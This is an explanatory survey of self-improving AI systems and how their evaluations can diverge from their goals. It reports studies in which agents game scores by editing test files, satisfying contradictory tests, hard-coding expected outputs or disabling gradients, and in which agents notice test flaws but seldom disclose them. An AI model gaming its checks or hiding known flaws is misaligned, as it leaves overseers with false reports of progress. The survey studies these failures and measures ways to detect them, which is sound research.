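# Passing an Evaluation and Recognising What It Leaves Out in Self-Improving AI Systems

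## The improvement loop and the two abilities

A self-improving AI system proposes changes to its own outputs, code, memory or weights (the numbers that training sets in a neural network) and keeps those that score well on some evaluation. I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine able to improve itself might set off an "intelligence explosion", and in 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical machine that rewrites its own software once it has proved the rewrite useful. Working systems are much more recent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026.

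Nearly all of those papers study systems that improve against a fixed, external evaluation. Such a system can become very good at passing its evaluation, but it may not also become good at recognising what the evaluation leaves out.

### One round of the loop

*Rehearse* (2026), a paper on automated machine-learning research, describes the simplest version of the improvement loop. The agent proposes a change to some training code, runs a full training job, and keeps the change if the metric improves. It then repeats the process, starting from the code with the changes kept so far. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that begins with a diagnosis. The system first works out from past runs what it does badly, then proposes a revision, evaluates it, and installs it if it passes.

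In each round of the system that *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes, a selection rule picks an earlier version of the agent as the parent. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, reads records of recent runs and proposes one bounded edit, along with the evidence for it, the root cause and the failures it predicts the edit will fix. Control code that the agent is not allowed to change checks that the edit touches at most 12 files, all of them permitted. It then grades the new version on held-in tasks, which the agent can learn from, and held-out tasks, which it cannot. The new version is kept only if neither score drops by more than 0.03 and its cost is at most 1.5 times that of the current version. If the gain is above 0.3, a human reviews the new version before it is activated, presumably because a gain that large is as likely to come from a broken test as from an excellent edit.

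### What the loop can change

A self-improving system can most easily change its answer. It drafts, criticises and redrafts with its weights frozen, and the improvement disappears when the task ends. Changes last longer when the system makes them to its harness, the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a language model into an agent. A self-improving system that rewrites the code it runs on is called a self-modifying agent. Other systems change their own weights by training on data they have produced.

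Pu and colleagues describe several ways to change a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent can add a line to its own prompt requiring tests before submission, which is a harness change. It can revise the rule that selects its training examples so that it learns from more corrected mistakes of this kind, which changes its weights. It can also revise the procedure it uses to revise such rules. This changes its improver, the part of the system that proposes changes, as distinct from the product those changes yield.

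A system can also change its evaluator, which is whatever scores its candidates. An evaluator may be a test suite, a benchmark, a learned reward model (a network trained to predict how people would rate an output) or a language model acting as judge. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from most to least reliable: proof checkers, tests (which are reliable but incomplete), learned judges, and the model's own confidence. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that an agent can adapt to a judge's biases instead of pursuing the actual objective.

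### A sorting function and its 100 tests

The target is what the people running the loop want to improve. The proxy is the score that the loop uses in place of the target to choose among changes. A small invented example shows how the two can diverge.

Suppose an agent has to improve a function that sorts lists of whole numbers. Each of 100 tests runs the function on a list, under a time limit, and compares the output with the correct answer. None of the test lists happens to contain the same number twice. The proxy is the number of tests passed, and the target is a function that quickly and correctly sorts any list its users have.

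The current version swaps neighbouring numbers until the list is in order. It is correct on every list but runs out of time on the three longest tests, so it scores 97. The agent proposes a faster version that lays out a row of boxes, one for each possible number, ticks the box of every number in the list, and reads off the ticked boxes from left to right. This version scores 100, and the loop keeps it. Later a teacher sorts the exam marks 70, 55, 70 and gets back 55, 70, because the second 70 ticked a box that was already ticked.

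A small fix is to store a count in each box instead of a tick, so that repeated numbers come out as often as they went in. This version also scores 100, so the score doesn't show which function loses data.

Repeated values are an omission here, meaning a part of the target that the evaluation does not measure (also called a blind spot). Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, timed routines for sorting three numbers on all 13 possible ordering patterns. Only six of those patterns have no ties, so tests without duplicates miss more than half.

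A test can also leave something out of what it checks, even when its inputs are fine. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports a real case in which GenProg, a program that repairs code by simulated evolution, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests measured only whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which is never out of order. *Using Relational Problems to Teach Property-Based Testing* (2020) distinguishes three properties that a checker of sorted output should enforce: the output is in order, has the same size as the input and contains the same elements. The ticking version breaks only the size requirement, so a checker that looked only at order and at which values appear would pass it even on a list full of duplicates.

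### Proxy exploitation and outside checks

Proxy exploitation, which most of the literature calls reward hacking, means raising the proxy while leaving the target unchanged or worse. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand anecdotes of surprising machine behaviour, many of them about systems that met a task's literal requirements without achieving its purpose.

Skalse and colleagues gave a formal condition in 2022, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates. Write P for the proxy and T for the target. The pair is hackable if there are two candidates a and b such that

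P(a) > P(b) and T(a) < T(b).

Let a be the ticking version and b the slow one that swaps neighbours. P(a) is 100 and P(b) is 97. T(a) is lower than T(b) if users' lists contain repeated numbers more often than they are too long to sort in time. The condition only establishes that such a pair exists. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that the condition doesn't establish whether the candidate that optimisation reaches does good or harm.

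The target can fall even if the system does not deliberately game the evaluation. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this with a benchmark that scores each task under a timeout. The starting program solves all 100 tasks, but too slowly, so its timed score is 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one more task and breaks its solution to another. After i updates, the program solves i tasks in time, solves 100 − 2i too late and fails i outright. The timed score rises by one at every step, so an acceptance rule that measures it without error accepts every update. After 50 updates, the timed score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks the program can solve at all has fallen from 100 to 50. As a remedy, the paper proposes occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time budget.

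That remedy is a step towards an outside check, which is a measurement of the target that the system did not write, cannot see and does not use to choose changes. People tend to miss the last condition. The held-out tasks in *Infinity Machine* help to decide which versions survive, so they are part of the proxy, however well hidden they are. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) comes closer to an outside check. It gives an agent four hours on one graphics processor to improve a training algorithm, with unlimited use of a proxy metric that takes little compute. The agent then submits its code, and a separate evaluator, fixed in advance, computes a final metric that the agent cannot run.

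*Chasing the Public Score* (2026) uses a check of this kind to define exploitation. It gave coding agents 200 labelled examples for public scoring and kept another 200 private. An agent exploits the public score when it uses the public labels as a shortcut and the gain does not carry over to the private examples. For the sorting function, a private file of real users' lists would serve the same purpose. A self-score, the score a system gets on tests it wrote itself, would not, because an agent that never thought of duplicates would probably not write a test for them.

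### Three grades of recognition

Passing an evaluation means raising the proxy score. Recognition means correctly judging what the proxy leaves out of the target. The judgement has to be specific, such as "No test includes a repeated number, and this version drops repeats." Saying "The tests may be incomplete" does not count, because that is true of every test suite.

The least demanding grade is naming an omission when asked. Someone shows the agent the function and the 100 tests and asks what the tests would fail to catch, and the agent answers that they would miss repeated numbers. The question helps a good deal, because it suggests that there is something to find. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contains a striking instance. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, caught OpenAI's model o3 planning to exploit a scoring program and then asked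 whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. The model answered "no" 10 times out of 10. (On some other tasks it reliably judged that its exploits did fit the intention.)

A higher grade is reporting the omission without being asked. For example, the agent submits its sorting function with a note that none of the tests contains duplicates. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, show that models can recognise a problem with a test and still not report it. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. In one task, the specification said to ignore case and punctuation when checking for palindromes, but a test required the code to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of episodes, by editing the test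 file or by writing code that satisfied the bad test. These three models recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it 27% of the time.

Systems may sometimes fail to report defects because they have no obvious place to do so. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) introduced tasks of this kind, and according to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), an option to stop lowered cheating on the benchmark from 54% to 9%. The benchmark did not record stopping as a separate outcome, so the drop alone does not show how often systems reported a defect. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) scores reports on whether they diagnose the defect accurately.

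The most demanding grade is changing one's own search because of the omission. The sorting agent writes some lists with duplicates, runs every candidate on them, and rejects the ticking version even though it scored 100. The agent loses no score by doing this, because the counting version also scores 100. If the counting version had been slightly too slow for one test and scored 99, the agent would have to choose the lower-scoring version, and a loop that keeps whatever scores highest would undo that choice.

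A higher grade doesn't always include the lower ones. An agent might switch to counts without telling anyone, and then the function would be right but whoever wrote the tests still wouldn't know that they miss a case.

### Finding a gap and using it

An agent that notices that no test contains duplicates can also choose ticks over counts on purpose, because ticks are simpler and every test will still pass. This may take exactly the same knowledge as a good report, used for the opposite purpose. The resulting code is identical to that of an agent that never thought about duplicates, so neither the function nor its score shows whether the agent noticed the gap.

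Exploiting a gap in an evaluation is therefore poor evidence that a system recognises the gap. GenProg had no concept of sorting and found the empty list by trial and error. METR similarly contrasts older game-playing programs, which could not have known what their designers meant, with recent language models, which can often explain it. The difference hardly matters to whoever designs the evaluation because, as *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) puts it, every available action that can improve the score belongs to the effective task.

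Some of this behaviour may not be knowing misuse, though. Ozer and Nti's original instructions said that a task counts as accepted when all tests pass, so some models may have taken passing to be what the user wanted. When Ozer and Nti later added a sentence stating that the specification takes priority over a contradicting test, there was no cheating in any of the 280 episodes. A test of recognition therefore has to state the goal first. Otherwise, its results can't separate models that fail to notice what the evaluation leaves out from models that are unsure of the goal.

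The 95% figure also comes from an easy case. When a test contradicts a specification, an honest solution fails the test, and the agent can notice the failure. Nothing fails in the sorting example, so the agent has to notice what the evaluation leaves out. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a limit on this. If an agent perceives two things identically when it meets them separately, it gives the same self-report for both, so the report cannot reveal that they differ. An agent that sees only scores therefore cannot report a difference between the ticking and counting versions, because both score 100. The limit does not apply to an agent that can also read the code and the sentence "sorts any list". To recognise what an evaluation leaves out, an agent needs some source of information about the target besides the score.

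### The question across generations

Recognition may rise, stay level or fall as the score rises over generations. Suppose the first version of the sorting agent writes functions that score 70 and the fortieth writes functions that score 100. Recognition has risen if only the fortieth points out the missing duplicates, and fallen if only the first does.

Each grade needs its own answer, because one can improve while another declines. *ImpossibleBench* found that stronger models generally cheat more, but they may also be better at naming the problem when asked. The answer also depends on which part of the system is examined. A sorting function cannot recognise anything, so the question applies only to the improver that wrote it. In a self-modifying agent, the improver itself may change, and a later generation can lose an ability that an earlier one had. There is little direct evidence. In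 July 2026, Chen and colleagues wrote that there was still no benchmark that gave systems deliberately stale objectives and scored them on whether they noticed.

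## Does selecting for a score also select for noticing its omissions?

There is so little direct evidence on whether agents get better or worse at recognising omissions over generations that predictions have to rest on how selection works. A loop that keeps high scorers makes a trait more common only if agents with that trait tend to score higher. The disagreement is therefore about whether agents that recognise omissions score higher than agents that don't, and if so, why.

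### Ten lax tests

Suppose a loop scores agents on 100 programming tasks, each with one test. Ninety of the tests compare the program's output with the correct answer. The other ten check only that the output is sorted, so an empty list passes, as it did for GenProg. The tasks with these ten tests are too hard for any agent in the loop, so an honest attempt at one runs out of time and fails.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the tests for ten of them accept an empty list. Three agents can each solve 70 of the other 90 tasks but none of those ten. The oblivious agent doesn't notice the flaw and scores 70. The reporting agent notices it, writes a note about it, submits honest attempts anyway and also scores 70. The exploiting agent submits empty lists for those ten and scores 80. A loop that selects for the score keeps the exploiting agent, although it solves no more tasks than the other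 two.

A rule that depends only on the score treats equal scores alike, so chance decides whether the oblivious or the reporting agent does better. The reporting agent may be at a slight disadvantage, because notes take time and some loops reject versions that use too many resources. Even if someone reads the note and fixes all ten tests, the reporting agent gains no advantage, because the exploiting agent's score drops to 70 and all three agents tie.

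If the loop keeps a large population, starts with equal numbers of each kind and copies every agent in proportion to its score, then after ten generations exploiting agents make up 66% of the population and the other two kinds 17% each. If the exploiting agents know that the tests are lax, the share of agents with this knowledge has risen from 67% to 83%, while the share that report the problem has fallen from 33% to 17%. Someone who only asked the agents to name flaws in the tests would conclude that recognition had improved. If the exploiting agents instead found the empty list by trial and error, the knowledge has also become rarer, because only the reporting agents had it.

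The general rule is short. Write P for an agent's score and R for any trait, for example 1 if the agent reports lax tests and 0 if it doesn't. When a loop copies agents in proportion to their scores, the average of R changes in one generation by

Cov(P, R) / (average of P).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if high scorers tend to have more of the trait. In the example, it is positive for knowing about the lax tests and negative for reporting them. If a trait is unrelated to the score, selection changes it only by chance. The rule leaves out changes to R that come from new edits.

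Pu and colleagues describe a security experiment by Roesner and Kohno that shows an unmeasured trait can persist. Roesner and Kohno studied a system in which a meta-agent edits both a task agent and its own procedure for making edits. They planted benchmark tasks that used self-signed security certificates, and the meta-agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. Presumably selection didn't remove the instruction because the clean benchmark gave no points for secure connections.

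### A perfect self-improver with an incomplete goal

Better reasoning about each change would not solve the problem by itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-rewriting machine designed to make no mistakes in judging its changes. The machine starts with ordinary software for its task, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms describing its hardware, its environment, its own code and a utility function u, which formally defines success. Before each rewrite, it must prove that switching to the new code gives higher utility than keeping the old code, which would go on searching for better rewrites.

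The machine can even replace u, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to u. Suppose u rewards correct sorting of lists without repeats, and the ticking and counting functions from the earlier example run equally fast. The machine can never prove that counting is better, because the two are equally good according to u. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed rule, under which the machine accepts any rewrite it can prove is no worse. Under that rule it could replace ticking with counting, but it could just as easily replace counting with ticking.

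Schmidhuber mentions a more extreme case, in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible, and so may delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher. By the same reasoning, if the ability to notice omissions takes time and adds nothing to u, the machine could prove that it should delete that ability too.

This depends on what u includes. If u were the total reward that users give over the machine's lifetime, complaints about missing exam marks would lower it, and the machine could prove that counting is better. But u would then account for repeated numbers, so they would no longer be an omission.

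### How complete a proxy would have to be

A proxy that leaves something out might still be safe to select on. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines when a proxy and its target are unhackable, meaning that raising the proxy can never lower the target.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but it can't raise its score by doing less for the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

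However, the safe case no longer holds if the robot can also clean a room on some days and not others. Cleaning only the attic, every other day, scores an average of 0.5 on the two-room proxy and is worth an average of 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 but is worth 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy score while lowering the target score. They proved that if an agent may choose among all policies, including randomised ones, an unhackable proxy must rank them exactly as the target does, unless the proxy or the target is constant. With a finite set of policies, some informative but incomplete proxy is always unhackable. But to find it, a designer would have to know which policies the agent might choose, and nobody can list in advance all the programs that a self-modifying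 agent might write.

They acknowledge that their definition is strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to proxies that correlate with the target under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the target than the reference policy does.

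Whether the ten lax tests make the pair hackable depends on the definition. If a fourth agent honestly solves 75 tasks, the exploiting agent outscores it by 80 to 75 while solving five fewer tasks, so the pair is hackable by the strict definition. The pair is not hackable by the looser definition if the oblivious agent is the reference, because the exploiting agent still solves 70 tasks. Someone who compares only the start and end of a run would therefore miss the five tasks the loop lost.

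### How far selection can go before the target falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how performance on the target changes as selection on a proxy gets stronger. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the raters. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and selected answers by the proxies' scores. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

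They expressed the strength of selection as a KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original distribution of answers. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward (the large model's score) followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d),

where a and b are constants fitted for each proxy. The slope of this curve is a − 2bd. Setting it to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b), where the true reward is a²/(4b). At twice that distance, the true reward is back where it started. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

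For reinforcement learning (training on the proxy's scores instead of picking among samples), the fitted formula is d(a − b log d), which peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the run into k stages and training a new proxy on fresh feedback for each would raise the final true reward by b·d·log k.

These measurements are from 2022 and used models of the GPT-3 era, but later work has found similar limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data to the picture. They used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the raters and trained proxies on between 600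 and 300,000 comparisons. The gain in true reward grew roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Selecting harder therefore stops helping once K reaches about log M.

The gain also grows very slowly with data. By this formula, doubling it means raising M to the fourth power, so a proxy trained on 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion. The exact form is less certain, since plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Under that form, doubling the gain would still mean squaring M.

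Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, and they compare this to the case of a proxy that ignores relevant features. On this account, omissions cause much of the fall. The proxy score keeps rising after true reward peaks, so an agent that sees only the proxy score can't tell that true reward has begun to fall.

Gao and colleagues also compared a policy of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion. The larger policy wrote better answers from the start, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same, so its greater ability did not protect it from over-optimising the proxy. This is weak evidence about current agents because the comparison covered only two sizes and neither model could knowingly manipulate a proxy. Gao and colleagues warned that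 their curves might not hold for models that can.

### Why recognition might come with ability

Selecting for a high score may also increase recognition, because both can come from the same habits. An agent that reads the specification closely, tries odd inputs and compares the results with what the user asked for will fix more bugs and pass more tests. Those habits would also lead it to notice that "sorts any list" includes lists with repeats and that no test contains one. General ability would then raise both score and recognition, so their covariance would be positive even if noticing an omission never earned a point. A reporting agent that solved 81 of the sound tasks would outscore the exploiting agent by honest means.

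This argument also uses the fact that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Schmidhuber relies on this when he points out that a machine can verify a proof very quickly once it has found one. An agent might similarly spot bad solutions to problems it cannot yet solve.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured language models' generation-verification gap, which is how much more accurate a model's answers become when it filters them with its own checks. For small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every method of checking, although they could answer a fair share of the questions. Medium and large models always had a positive gap when they reasoned step by step before judging. With some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pre-training. This is probably the best evidence that an ability close to recognition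 improves as models become more capable.

Checking an answer is still different from noticing an omission. In these experiments the model is given a question and a candidate answer to check. Once someone writes down the list 70, 55, 70 and the output 55, 70, almost any checker will see the mistake. Thinking of that list is the hard part, and it is closer to producing an answer than to checking one, so an agent could have a large generation-verification gap and still never think of testing repeats.

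Checking may also fail on harder problems, where it is most needed. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) studied models that improve using only their own feedback. Some tasks were Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. A model with 4 billion parameters improved on puzzles with two or three people, but its feedback wasn't useful enough for it to progress to puzzles with six to eight. Smaller models often changed correct answers into wrong ones, while models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with known answers. The paper suggests there is a capability threshold for this kind of self-improvement, but notes that other researchers have improved models as small as 1.5 billion parameters this way, so the threshold may depend on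 the task and the model family.

An agent can also score highly while judging its own reasoning poorly. Chen and colleagues cite work in which agents rediscovered physical laws in simulations. The agents reached the correct answer but defended a mechanism that their own data contradicted. They would have received full marks on an evaluation that checked only the answer.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

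Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models largely could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that naive attempts could make the answers worse. This suggests that a model can be capable without being able to recognise the faults in its own work. Much more capable models have appeared since then, and researchers have partly qualified the finding. Chen and colleagues report that a later analysis found unaided self-correction still has some value when a model revisits explicit, checkable constraints, but less when it revisits open-ended reasoning.

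This qualification supports part of the argument from ability. An agent can compare the tests with an explicit constraint such as "sorts any list". That comparison helps less when the specification itself leaves out the requirement, for instance if nobody wrote down that the sorting function must not modify the original list.

Chen and colleagues also describe a study of literary translation across nine language models and seven language pairs. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. Its effect on adequacy, meaning faithfulness to the original, was smaller and less consistent. The models moved the drafts towards their own way of writing instead of correcting mistakes.

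In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) revise their own answers for ten rounds, and measured how much of the text changed from one round to the next. Without outside information, the change fell by 55% overall between rounds 1–2 and rounds 6–7. It fell by 84% for Claude 3 Haiku and 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On arithmetic and coding tasks, accuracy stayed level or dropped slightly.

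In half of the 144 sequences, the model got one outside check at round three, such as a calculation or factual lookup. The text changed 28% more in the round after the check than in the round before it. Chen and colleagues take this to show that one verification step restores progress, but DeVilling measured only how much the text changed and reported no gain in accuracy for these runs. The instructions to improve answers without adding new information may also explain part of the 55% fall. The experiment does show that these models could keep revising without getting more answers right.

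None of these experiments involved selection across generations, so they can't determine the covariance. They do suggest that the benefits of ability depend on having something to check against, such as an explicit constraint or a test result. The argument from ability is therefore strongest for naming an omission when asked, since the question serves as a hint. It is weaker for reporting one unprompted, because an agent that finds more gaps can also exploit more of them. Consistent with this, *ImpossibleBench* found that stronger models generally cheat more.

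### What each side predicts over generations

Suppose someone runs a loop for forty generations and measures every version in several ways. The two arguments predict different results.

| Measurement | If recognition comes with ability | If only exploitation pays |
|---|---|---|
| Naming omissions when asked | Rises for all kinds of omission | Rises mainly for omissions that agents can exploit for points |
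| Reporting omissions unasked | Rises with the score | Stays level or falls |
| Exploiting lax tests | Stays rare or declines | Rises until the lax tests have no more points to give |
| Difference between the score and an outside check | Stays small | Widens |

As systems become more able, they could also get better at naming what an evaluation omits but report it less, because reporting doesn't raise their scores. One result from automated research doesn't fit neatly into either category. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of repeated research campaigns in which the agents' behaviour improved from one campaign to the next, but no knowledge of method accumulated.

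The outcome should also depend on what the loop can change. If it edits only the harness, the language model stays the same, so any change in recognition must come from new prompts, tools or memory. If it trains the weights, the model's general ability may also rise or fall, so the argument from ability is more likely to apply.

Running two copies of the loop from the same starting agent, one with the ten lax tests and the other with repaired versions, would help show which argument is right. A single run in which agents got better at naming the lax tests would not, because both capable agents and practised exploiters could do so. If recognition comes from ability, agents from both copies should get better at naming omissions in an unfamiliar test suite. If it comes from exploitation, only agents from the copy with lax tests should improve, and mostly on gaps similar to those that earned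 them points.

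## Measuring whether a higher score is a real gain

To find out which of these predictions holds for a particular loop, we first need to know how much of its rising score is real. Suppose a loop edits a coding agent for forty generations, and the agent's score rises from 60 to 80 on the tasks the loop uses, but only from 58 to 66 on tasks it never sees. The whole loop is then run four more times from the same starting agent, and the five gains on the unseen tasks are 8, 1, 9, −2 and 4 points, an average of 4. Letting the unchanged starting agent use the same computing time to make many attempts at each unseen task and submit the best gains 3 points on average. Self-improvement has therefore added about 1 point rather than 20, and the runs vary so much that even the 1 point is doubtful.

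### A procedure in five steps

The people running the loop should write down the target before the loop starts. Otherwise they can easily decide afterwards that whatever improved was the goal. For the sorting function, "sorts any list of whole numbers its users have" is enough to establish that the function must handle repeated numbers.

Next, they divide the tasks into visible ones, which the loop may use, and hidden ones, which they keep for an outside check. A random split won't reveal what the whole pool of tasks leaves out. If none of 200 test lists contains a repeated number, any 100 they hide won't contain one either. The hidden tests therefore have to come from the target instead of from the same pool as the visible ones.

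Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) built 30 large programming tasks this way in *SpecBench*. The visible tests check the features in a specification one at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features as real use would. They also ran the hidden tests from one task on a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs as a guide. The compiler passes the whole suite but only 83.3% of the hidden tests. Nearly all the failures involve faulty programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so holding back part of it would not have exposed the problem.

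The third step is to score every version the loop retains, not just the last, on both sets of tasks. In one *SpecBench* run, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The agent later produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the correct outputs for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it. Only a comparison of the two hidden scores shows that the loop discarded the better version.

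Scoring early versions also helps prevent the common mistake of treating a gap between visible and hidden scores at the end of a run as proof that the gain is false. The hidden tests may just be harder. If an agent goes from 40 to 70 on visible tasks and from 20 to 50 on hidden ones, the gap is 20 points at both the start and the end, and the full 30-point gain has carried over to the hidden tasks.

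The fourth step is to rerun the whole loop from the start to see whether it finds such a good agent again. Scoring the final agent several times only shows how noisy the scores are. The last step is to compare the result with what the same computing budget achieves without self-improvement, since almost any system does better with more attempts.

### Code that improves only on the proxy

In an earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (ICLR 2026, full text in an appendix to *SpecBench*), Zhao and colleagues measured how often loops of this kind produce gains that aren't real. They gave three models (Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude-Opus-4.5) 100 steps to improve a piece of code. At each step, the agent proposed edits, ran a public evaluation and used the scores to choose which version to develop further.

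Forty-three tasks came from Kernel-Bench and involved GPU kernels, small programs that perform a single neural network operation on a graphics processor. The proxy was the kernel's speed when run alone, and the target was how fast a complete model trains with the kernel built in. The other ten tasks came from ALE-Bench and involved problems such as scheduling and packing. Their proxy was the score on a limited set of test cases, and their target was the score on the full private set.

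Each model attempted each task three times in each of five configurations, one plain and four with some form of self-critique, for a total of 1,935 runs on kernels and 450 on ALE-Bench. A run counted as proxy exploitation if its result beat the starting code on the proxy but not on the target, or if it failed the private evaluation altogether.

By this count, 73.8% of the Kernel-Bench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs were exploitation. In the plain configuration, the Kernel-Bench rate was 84.0% for Claude-Opus-4.5, 81.0% for Gemini-3-Pro and 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate but the largest average difference between proxy and real gains.

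The gap between the share of kernel tasks with a proxy gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. (The abstract calls these two figures rates of reward hacking, which is hard to reconcile with the 73.8% for complete runs.) Zhao and colleagues suggest that the first steps find most of the legitimate gains and that later steps increasingly select exploits. This resembles the curves of Gao and colleagues, in which the proxy keeps rising after true reward has peaked.

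Some of these runs are clearly exploitation in the ordinary sense. One trick mentioned in the study is disabling gradients, which a network needs in order to learn. This makes a kernel faster in isolation but useless for training. However, the definition has no margin for error, so it also includes honest work. If an operation takes up 2% of training time, a kernel that doubles its speed saves about 1%, which ordinary variation in timing could hide. On ALE-Bench, a program that happens to suit the few public cases would also count as exploitation, even if the agent had made an honest attempt at the problem. The 73.8% and 46.8% are therefore best read as the shares of runs whose proxy gain would have misled someone.

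### Asking the agent to check itself

The four other configurations added a step called retrospection, in which the model reviewed its versions, code changes and scores and judged whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If it thought so, later prompts included the warning, but the scores and the selection rule stayed the same. In terms of the three grades of recognition, this step prompts the agent to name a problem and then relies on the agent to change its search.

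| When the agent reviewed its work | Exploitation on Kernel-Bench | Exploitation on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps cut exploitation on Kernel-Bench by 17 points, and reviewing each new best score cut it by 19. The first result may not hold up, because reviewing 10% or 20% of steps did not help and there is no obvious reason why 15% should. The second is more plausible, because an exploit would first benefit the system when it produced a new best score. But reviewing each new best score also raised exploitation on ALE-Bench by about 21 points, though the ALE-Bench figures are less certain because it had only ten tasks and rates for single models varied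 widely between repetitions. A self-check that helps on one benchmark and may do harm on another is not reliable enough to use without an outside check.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from the same kind of measurement. A loop rewrote a research agent's harness and selected versions by a numerical grade on tasks that included no kernels. The researchers then tested several versions on 38 combinations of a kernel and a training setting. The starting agent exploited the proxy in 55% of them, a later version in 39%, and a still later one in 32%. A human-designed agent did so in 39%.

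So exploitation fell along this lineage even though the grade never measured it, as the argument from ability predicts. The fall from 55% to 32% is about nine of the 38 combinations, which is probably more than chance. The last version's lead over the human-designed agent is about three combinations, which could easily be chance. The rates also don't show why exploitation fell. The later agents may have recognised bad kernels or just written better ones.

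### Gains in robotics and in general ability

Feedback can produce real gains and still leave a system unprepared for what the feedback omits. In *RLE-Bench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four hours to train models that control simulated robots. The agents could have a service score their work during development. In 29 of 36 sessions, the model the agent submitted beat the first one it had tested.

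In tasks where the agents could practise what the final evaluation would measure, the final score was within 5 points of the development score. Other tasks tested robustness, and their final evaluation disturbed the scene in ways the agents had never seen. In two sets of these robot tasks, LIBERO and RoboTwin, the final score was 19 and 41 points lower than the development score, respectively. Several agents guessed that ordinary practice left something out and changed their search to include disturbances they built themselves, but none closed the gap, so recognising an omission was not enough to fix it.

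The 36 sessions cover four tasks, about nine sessions each, so the two losses are based on few runs. They are also based only on final scores. Without hidden scores for the first models, nobody can tell how much of the improvement carried over to disturbed scenes.

Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, let an agent improve its own weights and harness over ten rounds of up to three hours each. The agent started as Qwen3.8-27B, and each new version ran the next round. In some runs, it could ask for its score on a named benchmark.

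| Benchmark named as the goal | Items | Score at the start | Score after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
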